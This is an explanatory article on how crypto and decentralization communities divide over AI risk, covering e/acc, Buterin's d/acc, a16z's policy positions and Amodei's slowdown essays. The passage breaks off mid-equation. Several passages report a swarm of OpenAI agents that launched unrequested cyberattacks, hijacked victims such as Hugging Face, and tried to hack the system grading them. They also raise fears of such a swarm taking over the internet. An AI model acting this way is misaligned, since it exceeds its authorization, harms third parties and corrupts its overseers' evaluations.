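# Divisions over AI risk within crypto and decentralization communities

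## The two camps and the ideas they share

Cryptocurrency began as an attempt to run money without banks or governments, and the people who build and fund it have since tried to do the same with contracts, voting and social media. Since about 2022 they have also been arguing about artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want companies to develop AI as fast as they can and oppose letting any central authority slow it down. Defensive accelerationists (d/acc) follow Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network, who thinks AI might wipe out or disempower humanity but distrusts most proposals to put someone in charge of preventing it. The camps have much in common, including enthusiasm for technology and a dislike of concentrated power, but they disagree over whether anyone should be able to slow AI down and, if so, who.

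### Who the decentralists are

A decentralist wants many parties to share control over technology, and may hold any view on AI risk. Many decentralists work outside crypto, on open-source software or privacy tools, and crypto also has many owners who aren't decentralists and hold coins because they expect the price to rise. The AI dispute mostly involves the developers who write the software for crypto networks, the operators who run it on their machines, and the companies and venture funds that pay for the work. One especially prominent fund is a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto that set off much of the public argument.

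Above all, these people share a distrust of single points of control. Buterin proposed Ethereum in late 2013, and Seven Stories Press, which published his *Proof of Stake*, describes the aim as replacing government and corporate power with "power shared among users". The same distrust extends to dangerous technology. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) describes polls on three platforms that asked whether people would rather let one body monopolize a technology too dangerous for general use or make everyone wait ten years for it. Buterin tried three candidates for the monopolist, and respondents voted overwhelmingly for delay every time. The result surprised him, and an outsider would not expect it from technophiles either. However, informal polls of his online followers are weak evidence about crypto owners at large.

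Decentralists also tend to prefer open source software, whose code anyone can inspect, copy or change. Users who can read the code don't have to trust the developer's account of what it does. Balvi, a health-research fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, requires every project it supports to be open source. The nearest equivalent in AI is open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or change it.

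Decentralists also prefer to have software, rather than officials, enforce rules where possible.

### Blockchains, signatures and proofs

A blockchain is a shared record, usually of who owns what. Many computers with different owners each keep a copy. To send money, a person broadcasts an instruction to these computers. They check that it follows the rules (for example, that the sender has the money), group valid instructions into a block, and add the block to the record through a voting or lottery procedure that no single participant controls. Each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link, and the other computers reject the altered copy. Buterin compares a blockchain to a "shared hard drive" that depends on no central actor.

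Ethereum's record holds programs, called smart contracts, as well as balances. Once a smart contract is on the network, every computer runs it the same way, and nobody can make an exception unless the program allows it or the participants agree to change the network itself. But the code can have flaws. In 2016 an attacker exploited one in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that ran on code and members' votes, and drained a large part of its money. A blockchain builder writing in Fortune (2026) recalls that independent audits of smart contracts became standard practice only afterwards.

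A digital signature proves who approved a message. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a mathematically related number, the public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that message. Changing a single character of the message makes the signature invalid, and a well-designed scheme leaves no practical way to forge one without the private key. Crypto users authorize payments with these signatures. A group can also require several signatures, so that money moves only if, say, three named people all sign. Buterin's design for a pause built into AI chips uses the same method.

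A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In Buterin's example, a government has signed the digital data in a passport. The holder's phone privately checks that signature and produces a short proof that the check succeeded. A website can then confirm that the visitor is a unique citizen of some country without learning which citizen. By late 2023, thousands of people had used Zupass, an application built on such proofs, for ticketing at the Devconnect conference. An AI developer might use such a proof to show that it had kept to a limit without handing over its model. A verifiable limit is a restriction on AI development where outsiders can check compliance for themselves.

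### Compute and catastrophic risk

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each round requires arithmetic on billions of numbers or more, so frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) fill data centers with specialized chips. Running a trained model also takes compute, and it takes more now that models reason at length before answering.

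The amount of compute a frontier model needs keeps changing. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, pointed out that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had reached state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million in training costs, and that spending was shifting from training models to running them, as with OpenAI's o1. He still held that quality depends heavily on available compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach. If he is right, anyone who can restrict chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas, can limit the pace of AI development.

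Catastrophic AI risk covers several fears that people often confuse. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In the extreme case, it kills everyone. In his 2023 essay, Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which, by his summary, machine-learning researchers put the chance of that at 5 to 10 percent on average. Misuse means that people use AI to cause mass harm, for example by attacking computer networks or engineering a virus. Buterin noted that people could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the product within five days.

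Decentralists most naturally fear concentration of power. When OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, Buterin worried that similar managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep firm control of a whole country. Earlier despots were limited by how much they could monitor and how many people would willingly serve them, but automated surveillance and robot soldiers might remove both limits.

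These fears lead to different remedies. An authority strong enough to shut down a runaway system, or to find every would-be bioterrorist, would itself be a single point of control. Much of the disagreement among decentralists is about which danger they would rather accept.

### e/acc, d/acc and the builders in neither camp

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose members want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, without any central authority slowing it down. The name combines accelerationism, an older body of theory about speeding up capitalism and technological change, with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that counts AI-caused extinction among its main concerns. An account with the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022)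 published what they called a "physics-first" account of its principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a chip start-up. e/acc is not itself a crypto movement, but the two overlap. Verdon had got capital for Extropic from a side venture in NFTs, unique digital items that people trade on blockchains, and a week after the Forbes story he appeared on Upstream's podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023).

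Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is Buterin's program of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. The d also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential, where "differential" means that people should choose which technologies to speed up. Buterin sorts the protective ones into physical resilience, defense against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge contested claims online. Most of this has little to do with blockchains, and a good part of it would be worth doing even if AI posed no risk. In November 2024, Devcon, an Ethereum conference, held a day on d/acc, and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined Buterin for the closing panel. People still use the label loosely, and Buterin has remarked on some who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

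Many builders of decentralized AI belong to neither camp, and accounts of the split often leave them out. Some want AI to run on machines that many people own, others write open software for AI agents that anyone can operate, and they generally hope to keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. Some networks, including Bittensor, pay contributors in tokens for AI work. These builders' views on catastrophic risk are less clear. The description of Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists decentralized AI among the d/acc fields, alongside bio defense and neurotechnology. Two months later, Buterin placed decentralized AI enthusiasts closer to a moderate, decentralized form of e/acc and complained that they paid too little attention to defense. They have a direct stake in the argument because a worldwide limit on compute could cut off the machines they depend on. Such a limit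 would also become harder to enforce if they succeeded in training strong models on scattered hardware.

### From the manifesto to the calls for a slowdown

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets. Buterin answered with "My techno-optimism" on 27 November, ten days after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that he sympathized with e/acc in many contexts, but proposed d/acc as an alternative.

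In "d/acc: one year later", published on 5 January 2025, Buterin responded to the objection he had found most compelling. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be only about six years away, too soon for defensive technology alone to be enough. He supported legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a hardware pause capability that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

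Buterin and Verdon debated the matter face to face in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast of about 90 minutes that a16z crypto released on 25 March 2026. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them.

Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for a slowdown. He had thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense, but in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The best-known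 victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Neither essay called for a halt. Amodei described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable",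 in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan therefore differs from Buterin's hardware pause. Embedded evaluators are a step toward a verifiable limit, but companies and governments would still set the pace, which a decentralist has reason to object to.

Meanwhile, a dispute had begun over what worried employees of AI companies should do. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that these employees should quit and alert the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with him but noted that Alexander still favored his Plan A, a global pause. Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which criticized Alexander's Plan C, in which safety-minded AI companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe.

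Buterin opened that reply with two forecasts. If AI turns out to be another industrial revolution, people will naturally want to share it with all humanity, but if superintelligence able to destroy the world is less than three years away, they will naturally be horrified that anyone is building it. He claimed only medium confidence in anything he wrote there, and thought anyone more confident about the future was "totally crazy". A decentralist who is equally unsure has to find a policy that is tolerable under both forecasts, which is harder than arguing from just one.

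### What the evidence can show

Essays and posts record what the leading figures will defend in public, though their followers may believe something else. In a debate each side has to answer objections that an essayist can skip, but a debate still shows only the views of a few people on one occasion. Engineering tests can establish whether a chip could enforce a pause, or whether an outsider could tell what a data center is doing, but not whether decentralists would accept either. The histories of crypto networks are better evidence on that point, because operators and users have had to decide, with their own money at stake, whether to halt or rewrite a system they had promised to leave alone. However, how people responded to a stolen fund is only a rough guide to how they would respond to a dangerous AI. Surveys cover more than the leading figures, but their results depend on who answers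 and how the pollster words the questions. Donations and lobbying records show what the richest people and companies will pay for, which may be far from what most members want because wealth in the community is very unevenly spread.

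## The written case against AI oversight

Opponents of AI oversight in and around crypto make several different arguments. The founders of e/acc argue from physics that nobody can steer a civilization well enough to deserve control of it. Investors at a16z say people will die waiting for better medicine. Founders of crypto companies mostly fear what a government would do with power over AI. A reader can reject one of these arguments and still accept another. The opponents also disagree about which rules they could accept, more than their critics tend to notice.

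### From heat to markets

e/acc's founding text is short and rough. Beff Jezos and bayeslord introduced it as "quickly put together" notes, and Jezos's first announcement, which The New Atlantis quotes, called the movement a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". But Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, evidently means it. He defended much the same argument in 2026 in a long interview with another physicist, Steve Hsu, on the podcast Manifold.

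The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at capturing that energy and using it to maintain or copy themselves. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns more of it into entropy. They argue that life replicates because more copies use up free energy faster, and that intelligence helps living things find new sources of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources as animals do. In their view, capitalism directs resources to whichever of these civilization finds useful, so they consider it a form of intelligence, as does the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land.

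England's work does contain an exponential relation, but it is narrower than this. Suppose a system can change from state A to state B, as when one bacterium in a dish of food becomes two. Write p(A→B) for the probability of that change over some period, and p(B→A) for the probability of the reverse. England showed in 2013 that

total entropy produced ≥ k × ln[ p(A→B) / p(B→A) ],

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Two bacteria practically never turn back into one bacterium and its food. The ratio is therefore astronomically large, and cell division must produce at least a certain amount of entropy, mostly by giving off heat.

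The inequality sets a minimum on the energy dissipated by changes that are hard to undo. It doesn't imply that the future that dissipates the most energy is the most likely. A forest fire uses up a forest's free energy far faster than the trees would have, and leaves less life behind. The inequality also doesn't determine how quickly anything happens. Petrol can sit in a tank for years, although burning it would release a lot of heat. England's broader hypothesis, that driven matter often drifts toward states that are good at absorbing energy, has some support from simulated chemical systems. Applying it to stock markets is an analogy. Still, it's easy to see the appeal of the popular version, in which, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* puts it, one simple principle favors "ever more complex, intelligent and productive life" over the alternative.

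### The step from physics to "ought"

So far Beff Jezos and bayeslord have only described what matter tends to do. They start recommending something when they give e/acc the goal of helping this process accelerate, and later when they speak of following the "will of the universe". Critics call this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. Beneath the original post, a reader illustrated the mistake with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because her decaying body will return useful nutrients to the soil, which is true but doesn't justify letting her die.

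Some e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless because nobody can win. Verdon similarly told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. But in the same interview, he warned that "doomers" (his word for people who fear AI catastrophe) might create a world government that stifles progress. He has little reason to oppose them unless they could do that, but if they could, progress isn't inevitable and he needs some other reason for wanting it.

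His more careful answer is to define the good in physical terms from the start. Many effective altruists, he says, want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He argues that pain is only a noisy signal that an organism is in danger, and proposes measuring survival directly by how much free energy is captured. For a whole civilization, that means its place on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. This at least makes the moral premise explicit. But even if evolution explains why people feel pain, pain may matter for other reasons too. One criticism on rationalist forums is that e/acc's founders noticed that energy use tends to rise alongside things they like, such as health and knowledge, and then made energy use the goal.

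Verdon also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". He argues that anything you want to preserve, such as your family or your ideas, has to compete in a changing world, and that those who refuse new technology will fade out. This is ordinary prudence, and it is persuasive for competition between countries or companies. It is less convincing for competition between humans and machines, because if AI systems end up outcompeting people, accelerating AI will have caused that outcome.

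### Whether humans have to survive

Opponents often accuse e/acc of not caring whether humanity goes extinct, and they can find much in its founding notes to cite. There, Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare keeping humans at the center of the future to putting Earth at the center of the cosmos. Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist.

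But they do care about consciousness, which some of their critics miss. They expect minds to spread beyond Earth on other kinds of hardware, and they tell readers not to worry about intelligent machines with no inner life, because evolution will favor conscious ones. Their argument depends heavily on that last claim, but they give almost no support for it. Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a machine more competitive. If it doesn't, the process they want to accelerate could fill the galaxy with factories and leave no conscious beings to enjoy them.

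Hsu raised the objection with Verdon that some people don't care how wonderful the successors are if humans go away. Verdon replied that wanting your own genes to continue is an evolved bias that people should step back from. He also argued that humans can't stay as they are anyway, because a species that never changes can't survive in its environment forever. He expects some people to try re-engineering their biology with AI's help and others to try merging with machines. He wants humans and AI to have a symbiotic relationship, so he isn't indifferent to people, but unlike most of his critics, he doesn't think human survival should override the rest of the project.

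He also thinks the danger is overstated. Current AI systems, he said, have little or no interest in surviving; they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. If that changes, he thinks threatening to bomb data centers would be likely to start a war with them. He also claims that people who dwell on AI doom help bring it about, much as research on dangerous viruses can lead to a lab leak. The comparison has some merit, but a system doesn't need a will to live to do damage. The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei, for example, was trying to gain access to its grading system.

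### Why no one is supposed to steer

In the founding notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord make a case against regulation that doesn't really depend on thermodynamics. They argue that officials use crude models of how society will respond to a rule, and that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. Even a government that watched everybody would have to simplify what it saw into terms a human could follow. They also argue that a hierarchy is fragile, because whoever corrupts the top controls the rest. Verdon added in 2026 that a central authority, however intelligent, can learn from only so many trials, while a market runs a great many at once.

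Friedrich Hayek made much the same case against economic planning, and it is a good one against a ministry that decides which AI systems to build. But a prohibition requires far less knowledge than a plan, which is why a city can set a speed limit without knowing where everyone is driving.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue for leaving things alone by citing the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose an economy is split equally between firms growing at 1 percent a year and firms growing at 3 percent. Average growth starts at 2 percent and rises at first by about 0.01 percentage points a year, because the faster firms gradually make up more of the economy. If the two groups instead grow at 0 and 4 percent, the average still starts at 2 percent, but the variance is four times as large, so the average rises four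 times as fast. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from the theorem that regulators slow improvement for everyone by making everyone behave alike.

The mathematics works because the losers shrink while others carry on, so it doesn't justify an experiment whose failure would kill the winners too. Hsu raised this point, suggesting that doomers would accept as much variance as possible if the risk of things going terribly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this tradeoff is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes, and a society that cuts them off becomes rigid and cracks. Yet regulators make this tradeoff constantly. Drug trials keep some useful medicines off the market along with some poisonous ones, and pharmaceutical research continues. Verdon has shown that caution sacrifices some benefits, which few of his opponents deny,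 but not that it must sacrifice all of them.

The founding notes of e/acc are about lost variance and don't mention incumbents, though people often attribute to e/acc the further claim that regulation only entrenches big companies. Verdon does make a version of that claim, noting a correlation between talk of doom and regulatory capture (rules that an industry's leaders have shaped to suit themselves), and so do the investors. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) ranked bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups. A $2 million safety audit is trivial for Google but might put a company with ten employees out of business.

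Legislators can respond by exempting small developers, as California's SB-1047 did with its threshold for training costs. This addresses the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but such a threshold may become outdated, since a model as cheap to train as DeepSeek v3 would have fallen far below it.

Verdon expects markets to do much to make AI safe. He says trade turns self-interest into a kind of altruism, because companies have to offer others something they want. He thinks a developer that listened to its customers wouldn't build one all-powerful system. He sees the greatest danger as a large gap in capability between whoever has the best AI and everyone else, so he wants many competing systems and supports open source as an imperfect way to get them. Competition would plausibly reduce that danger. But customers can only reward what they can see, and the price they pay doesn't include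 harm to strangers. A company that skips a month of safety testing also gets to market a month earlier. Markets will tend to produce AI systems that serve paying customers but aren't necessarily safe for everyone else.

### The cost of waiting

Marc Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" names Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's patron saints, but his argument there about AI is much simpler than theirs. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If people die because others were not free to build an AI that could have saved them, he calls those deaths a form of murder.

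The deaths from delaying AI are real and advocates of a pause should count them, but murder is the wrong word for a delay that someone accepts to avoid a larger disaster. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If mature AI medicine would save a third of them, a year's delay would lead to about 20 million deaths, or 0.25 percent of the world's 8 billion people. If we count only people alive now, the delay is justified only if it cuts the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 5 or 10 percent might well expect a carefully used year to achieve this. Andreessen would not, since his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralize people about technology. The argument about lives therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous people think AI is and whether anyone would use the extra time well.

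A second worry is that a pause might never end. Andreessen's favorite precedent is nuclear power. "We decided we didn't want nuclear power, right?" he said on The a16z Show in 2026, adding that Americans also gave up the space program and faster cars. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so useful, she says, people won't forget about it. She also thinks the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation.

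The nuclear example is stronger than Grace allows. The United States built hardly any reactors for decades, even though nobody forgot about them. But Andreessen's point has limits, because other countries, notably France, went ahead, and nothing prevented Americans from changing their minds. A pause with a fixed end date would also differ from a slow accumulation of licensing rules.

Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto argued against pausing AI in *The Case Against an AI Pause*, an episode with Theo Jaffee that the firm lists beside *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026), its reissue of the Buterin debate. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, took up the same subject in February on the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), where he recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating math. This slogan is too strong, since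 one could describe almost any technology as applied math or physics, including the bridges that governments already regulate. Its practical point is that the matrix multiplications that train a medical model look much like those that train a dangerous one, so a legislator can't simply ban certain equations and must instead regulate companies, data centers or uses.

Andreessen also worries that the world will end up running on Chinese AI, and thinks it matters a great deal which country wins. This is a strong reason against the United States pausing alone. It bears on a worldwide pause mainly as a reason to doubt that China would comply.

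### State capture and the right to run code

Hsu and Verdon argued together on political grounds that stopping dangerous AI would mean stopping everyone, because even Singapore would win if it carried on. They said this would require a world government, and whoever ran it could dominate the rest of humanity. Verdon added that such a government would have to watch "every ounce of compute" and ban whole branches of knowledge. He said democracy would be an illusion if there were only one permitted AI and it understood the public well enough to manufacture its consent, and that he would rather die than let that happen.

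Many decentralists who find the physics silly would agree with most of this argument. Its weakest part is the claim that control has to reach everyone. As long as frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialized chips, an agreement might only have to cover the sites that hold them. Countries have limited nuclear tests by treaty without merging their governments. If people learn to train frontier models on scattered home computers, Verdon's version of the argument becomes much harder to rebut.

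These investors' fear of the state also comes from personal experience. Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to AI. This is only Andreessen's account of a private conversation, but it helps explain why people who had already fought regulators over crypto saw AI regulation as a continuation of that fight.

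Verdon uses Anthropic as an example. He says the company built a uniquely powerful model, the government used it for warfare against the company's wishes, and then other customers lost access to it. He concludes that concentrating AI power had already backfired on the people who thought they could be trusted with it, and that none of this would have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had comparable models. That may be true, but the government would then have had three suppliers to choose from. Spreading a capability among companies in one country protects each company more than it protects the public from that country's government.

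Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, took the most absolute position, opposing any regulation of AI in a September 2023 post. He argued that rules have unintended consequences and kill competition, and that software and the internet had flourished because governments mostly left them alone. He thought the best protection was to decentralize AI and make it open source. But a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, so Armstrong's remedy is also the hardest to reverse if it is a mistake.

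Others appeal to free thought and free speech. Erik Voorhees, an early bitcoin entrepreneur, launched the AI service Venice in May 2024 with a call for the "separation of mind and state", which extends bitcoin supporters' older demand for a separation of money and state. On this view, asking an AI a question is close to thinking privately, so a government that supervises AI is also supervising thought. American courts have given programmers some support. The government had told Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing encryption software, and in 1996 a federal judge accepted his argument that source code is speech.

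That precedent fits open weights fairly well, since releasing a model is a kind of publishing. It fits training less well, because a right to publish a program doesn't obviously include a right to run it on a hundred thousand chips. But anyone who believes that people may run whatever code they like on their own hardware has a direct objection to Buterin's hardware pause, which would stop chips from running. They would object even though the pause would be temporary and no single government could trigger it.

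### The rules they accept

Writings from this camp differ in how strongly they oppose AI oversight, though people commonly describe the whole camp as hostile to any. Armstrong's post does oppose any oversight. Verdon comes close. He praised the current US administration's AI policy for leaning toward deregulation, and he advised people who want AI to turn out well to contribute to open source and join rival laboratories. The 2022 notes object to "over-regulating" technologies, which leaves room for a little regulation, but they don't specify how much.

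Some people at a16z think the necessary laws already exist. The firm spent part of an episode with the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky on the view that current laws may already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still fraud. Others at the firm accept new rules, provided that these target harmful uses rather than model development. They argue that definitions of AI go out of date quickly and that developers can find ways around rules that depend on them.

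In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, discussed New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 813, including where thresholds should lie and what companies should have to disclose. The podcast was a friendly venue because a16z owns its network. In December 2025 the firm published a roadmap for federal legislation that asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI, protect children and set one national standard for transparency about models. Under the roadmap, states could still police harmful uses within their borders but could not regulate how companies develop models.

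Molly White, a long-standing critic of the crypto industry, would not be surprised that a venture capital firm's principles lead to a single national standard. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, she dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin veneer over the tech industry's usual impulses. A single standard would suit a firm with investments in hundreds of start-ups, but it might also be good policy, since fifty different sets of state rules would hurt small companies most.

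A more serious problem is that a16z's rules mostly take effect after someone has done harm. Punishment deters criminals who expect to be caught, and damages discourage carelessness in companies that expect to be solvent. Neither helps much if the harm is the loss of control of an AI system, because there may be no one left to sue. The transparency standard would take effect earlier and give outsiders some information about what developers are building. But outsiders would have nothing to check that information against unless the law also limited what developers may build.

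## The written case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin agrees with much of the accelerationist case. In "My techno-optimism", he complained that American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and that bioethicists dwell on twenty people who die in an experiment while 200,000 die waiting for the treatment. Fortune (2023) noted that the essay also endorsed many parts of Andreessen's manifesto. But Buterin doesn't expect progress in general to deal with the dangers that particular technologies create.

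Buterin grants that people have fixed many of the problems industry caused. London's smog cleared, and the ozone layer is recovering. However, governments had to negotiate the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer, and decades of worry about the climate motivated the research that made solar panels cheap. He concludes that people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because companies maximizing profit won't do it for them. One early reader pointed out that people lived with smog and acid rain for years before dealing with them, and may not get a second try with a superintelligent AI. Buterin partly concedes this, since he sees AI as unlike other inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might replace humans as the dominant species.

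### Mountains and steppes

The main argument for d/acc is political. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin thinks it could survive this way partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He says the same of the upland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, who long avoided state rule. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer or be conquered. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. A new technology can shift the balance between attack and defense as mountains do, so people who want to stay free should build the protective technologies first.

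The historical evidence for this is thin. Afghanistan's mountains have helped defeat several empires, but the country has not become a liberal democracy. Denmark is flat and fell to Germany within a day in 1940, yet it is now one of the freest countries in the world. Denmark does rely on allies, which also make it harder to attack. Buterin claims only that free societies thrive best where defense is easy, which leaves room for exceptions.

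Buterin's second argument comes from his experience with Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects useful to Ethereum through quadratic funding. This method adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the total, so a hundred people giving $1 each count for 10,000, while one person giving $100 counts for only 100. The organizers then scale the results to fit the money available. In the fourth round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter influencers, which annoyed people. Buterin noticed that donors could support a project but not oppose one, so he proposed letting them pay to take money away from projects they opposed, an idea many people hated.

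He concluded that communities with nobody in charge are bad at deciding whom to punish, and that defensive technology lets them avoid some of these decisions. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, officials have less reason to punish people who spread a disease. This argument seems stronger than the one about Switzerland, because it holds even if geography has little to do with freedom.

### Four kinds of defense

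Two of Buterin's four fields protect the physical world, one at large scale and one at small. At the large scale, he is most interested in infrastructure that keeps working when supplies fail, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online after Russia invaded. Starlink is a slightly awkward example for an advocate of decentralization, because one company controls the whole network.

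At the small scale, Buterin wants to stop disease. In 2025 he estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid tests that show people when to stay home could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If these effects are independent, together they would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to one or below, and outbreaks would stop growing. The inputs are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment. Much of the appeal to Buterin is that most of this would work without lockdown orders.

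Buterin uses the term "cyber defense" for protecting information when reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. One example is formal verification, in which a developer writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification and a computer checks the proof. Buterin expects security to favor defenders eventually, because developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on their code before they release it. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, and that an attacker who gets such an AI first would find plenty of bugs. Some of his evidence is weak, since it includes a trend in bug rates that he had an AI tool compile. Many organizations also run old software that nobody is going to rewrite soon.

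He uses the term "info defense" for protection against threats like misinformation, where people don't agree on who the attacker is. His favorite example is Community Notes on X, where users write corrections to misleading posts. The software prioritizes notes that people across the political spectrum approve of over notes that are simply popular, so no official has to decide what is true.

### Tools that work both ways

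Critics object that you often can't separate defense from attack. A program that finds flaws for a developer will find them for a thief too. Buterin replies that people also argue about what counts as freedom, and nobody abandons freedom for that reason. He is wary of most military technology, because supporting it means trusting that whoever has the best weapons will remain good. An air filter is safer to promote because it's hard to use as a weapon. But the tools most relevant to AI are more like the flaw-finding program, where safety depends largely on whether developers get it before attackers do.

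Some fields may favor attack whatever people build. Another reader of the 2023 essay worried that manipulation is one of them. The reader argued that an AI can be trained to persuade people by rewarding it when they change their minds, but one that protects people has to learn to tell manipulation from a good argument, which is much harder to teach. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in 2025 when he asked where the AI was that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

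Buterin proposes giving everyone an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest, so that a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI has help from one that is only slightly weaker. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumors. The app shows that people can build such tools, but catching a known scam is far easier than resisting a superintelligence.

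Even a good defense may not last. The Mohists of ancient China reduced the toll of invasions by helping cities build better fortifications, but siege engineers eventually learned to overcome them.

### Three ways to get it wrong

In his 2025 essay, Buterin explained d/acc by asking what happens to people who give up one part of it. Those who drop "defensive" get something like e/acc with decentralization. They may prevent the dictatorship they fear, but where attack is easy, someone can always cause a catastrophe, or offer protection from one and then never give up power. He thinks they also have no good answer to the risk that AI systems as a group push humans aside.

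Many of these people hope that a large number of competing AIs will keep one another in check. Buterin doubts it, partly because of what it took to prevent concentration within Ethereum. The share of the network running on Prysm, once its dominant software, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only after people made a deliberate effort to reduce it. On the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 he gave a mathematical reason as well. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a leader with a 10 percent advantage keeps a 10 percent advantage. If better AIs improve faster, the gap widens. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's capability x follows

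dx/dt = x²,

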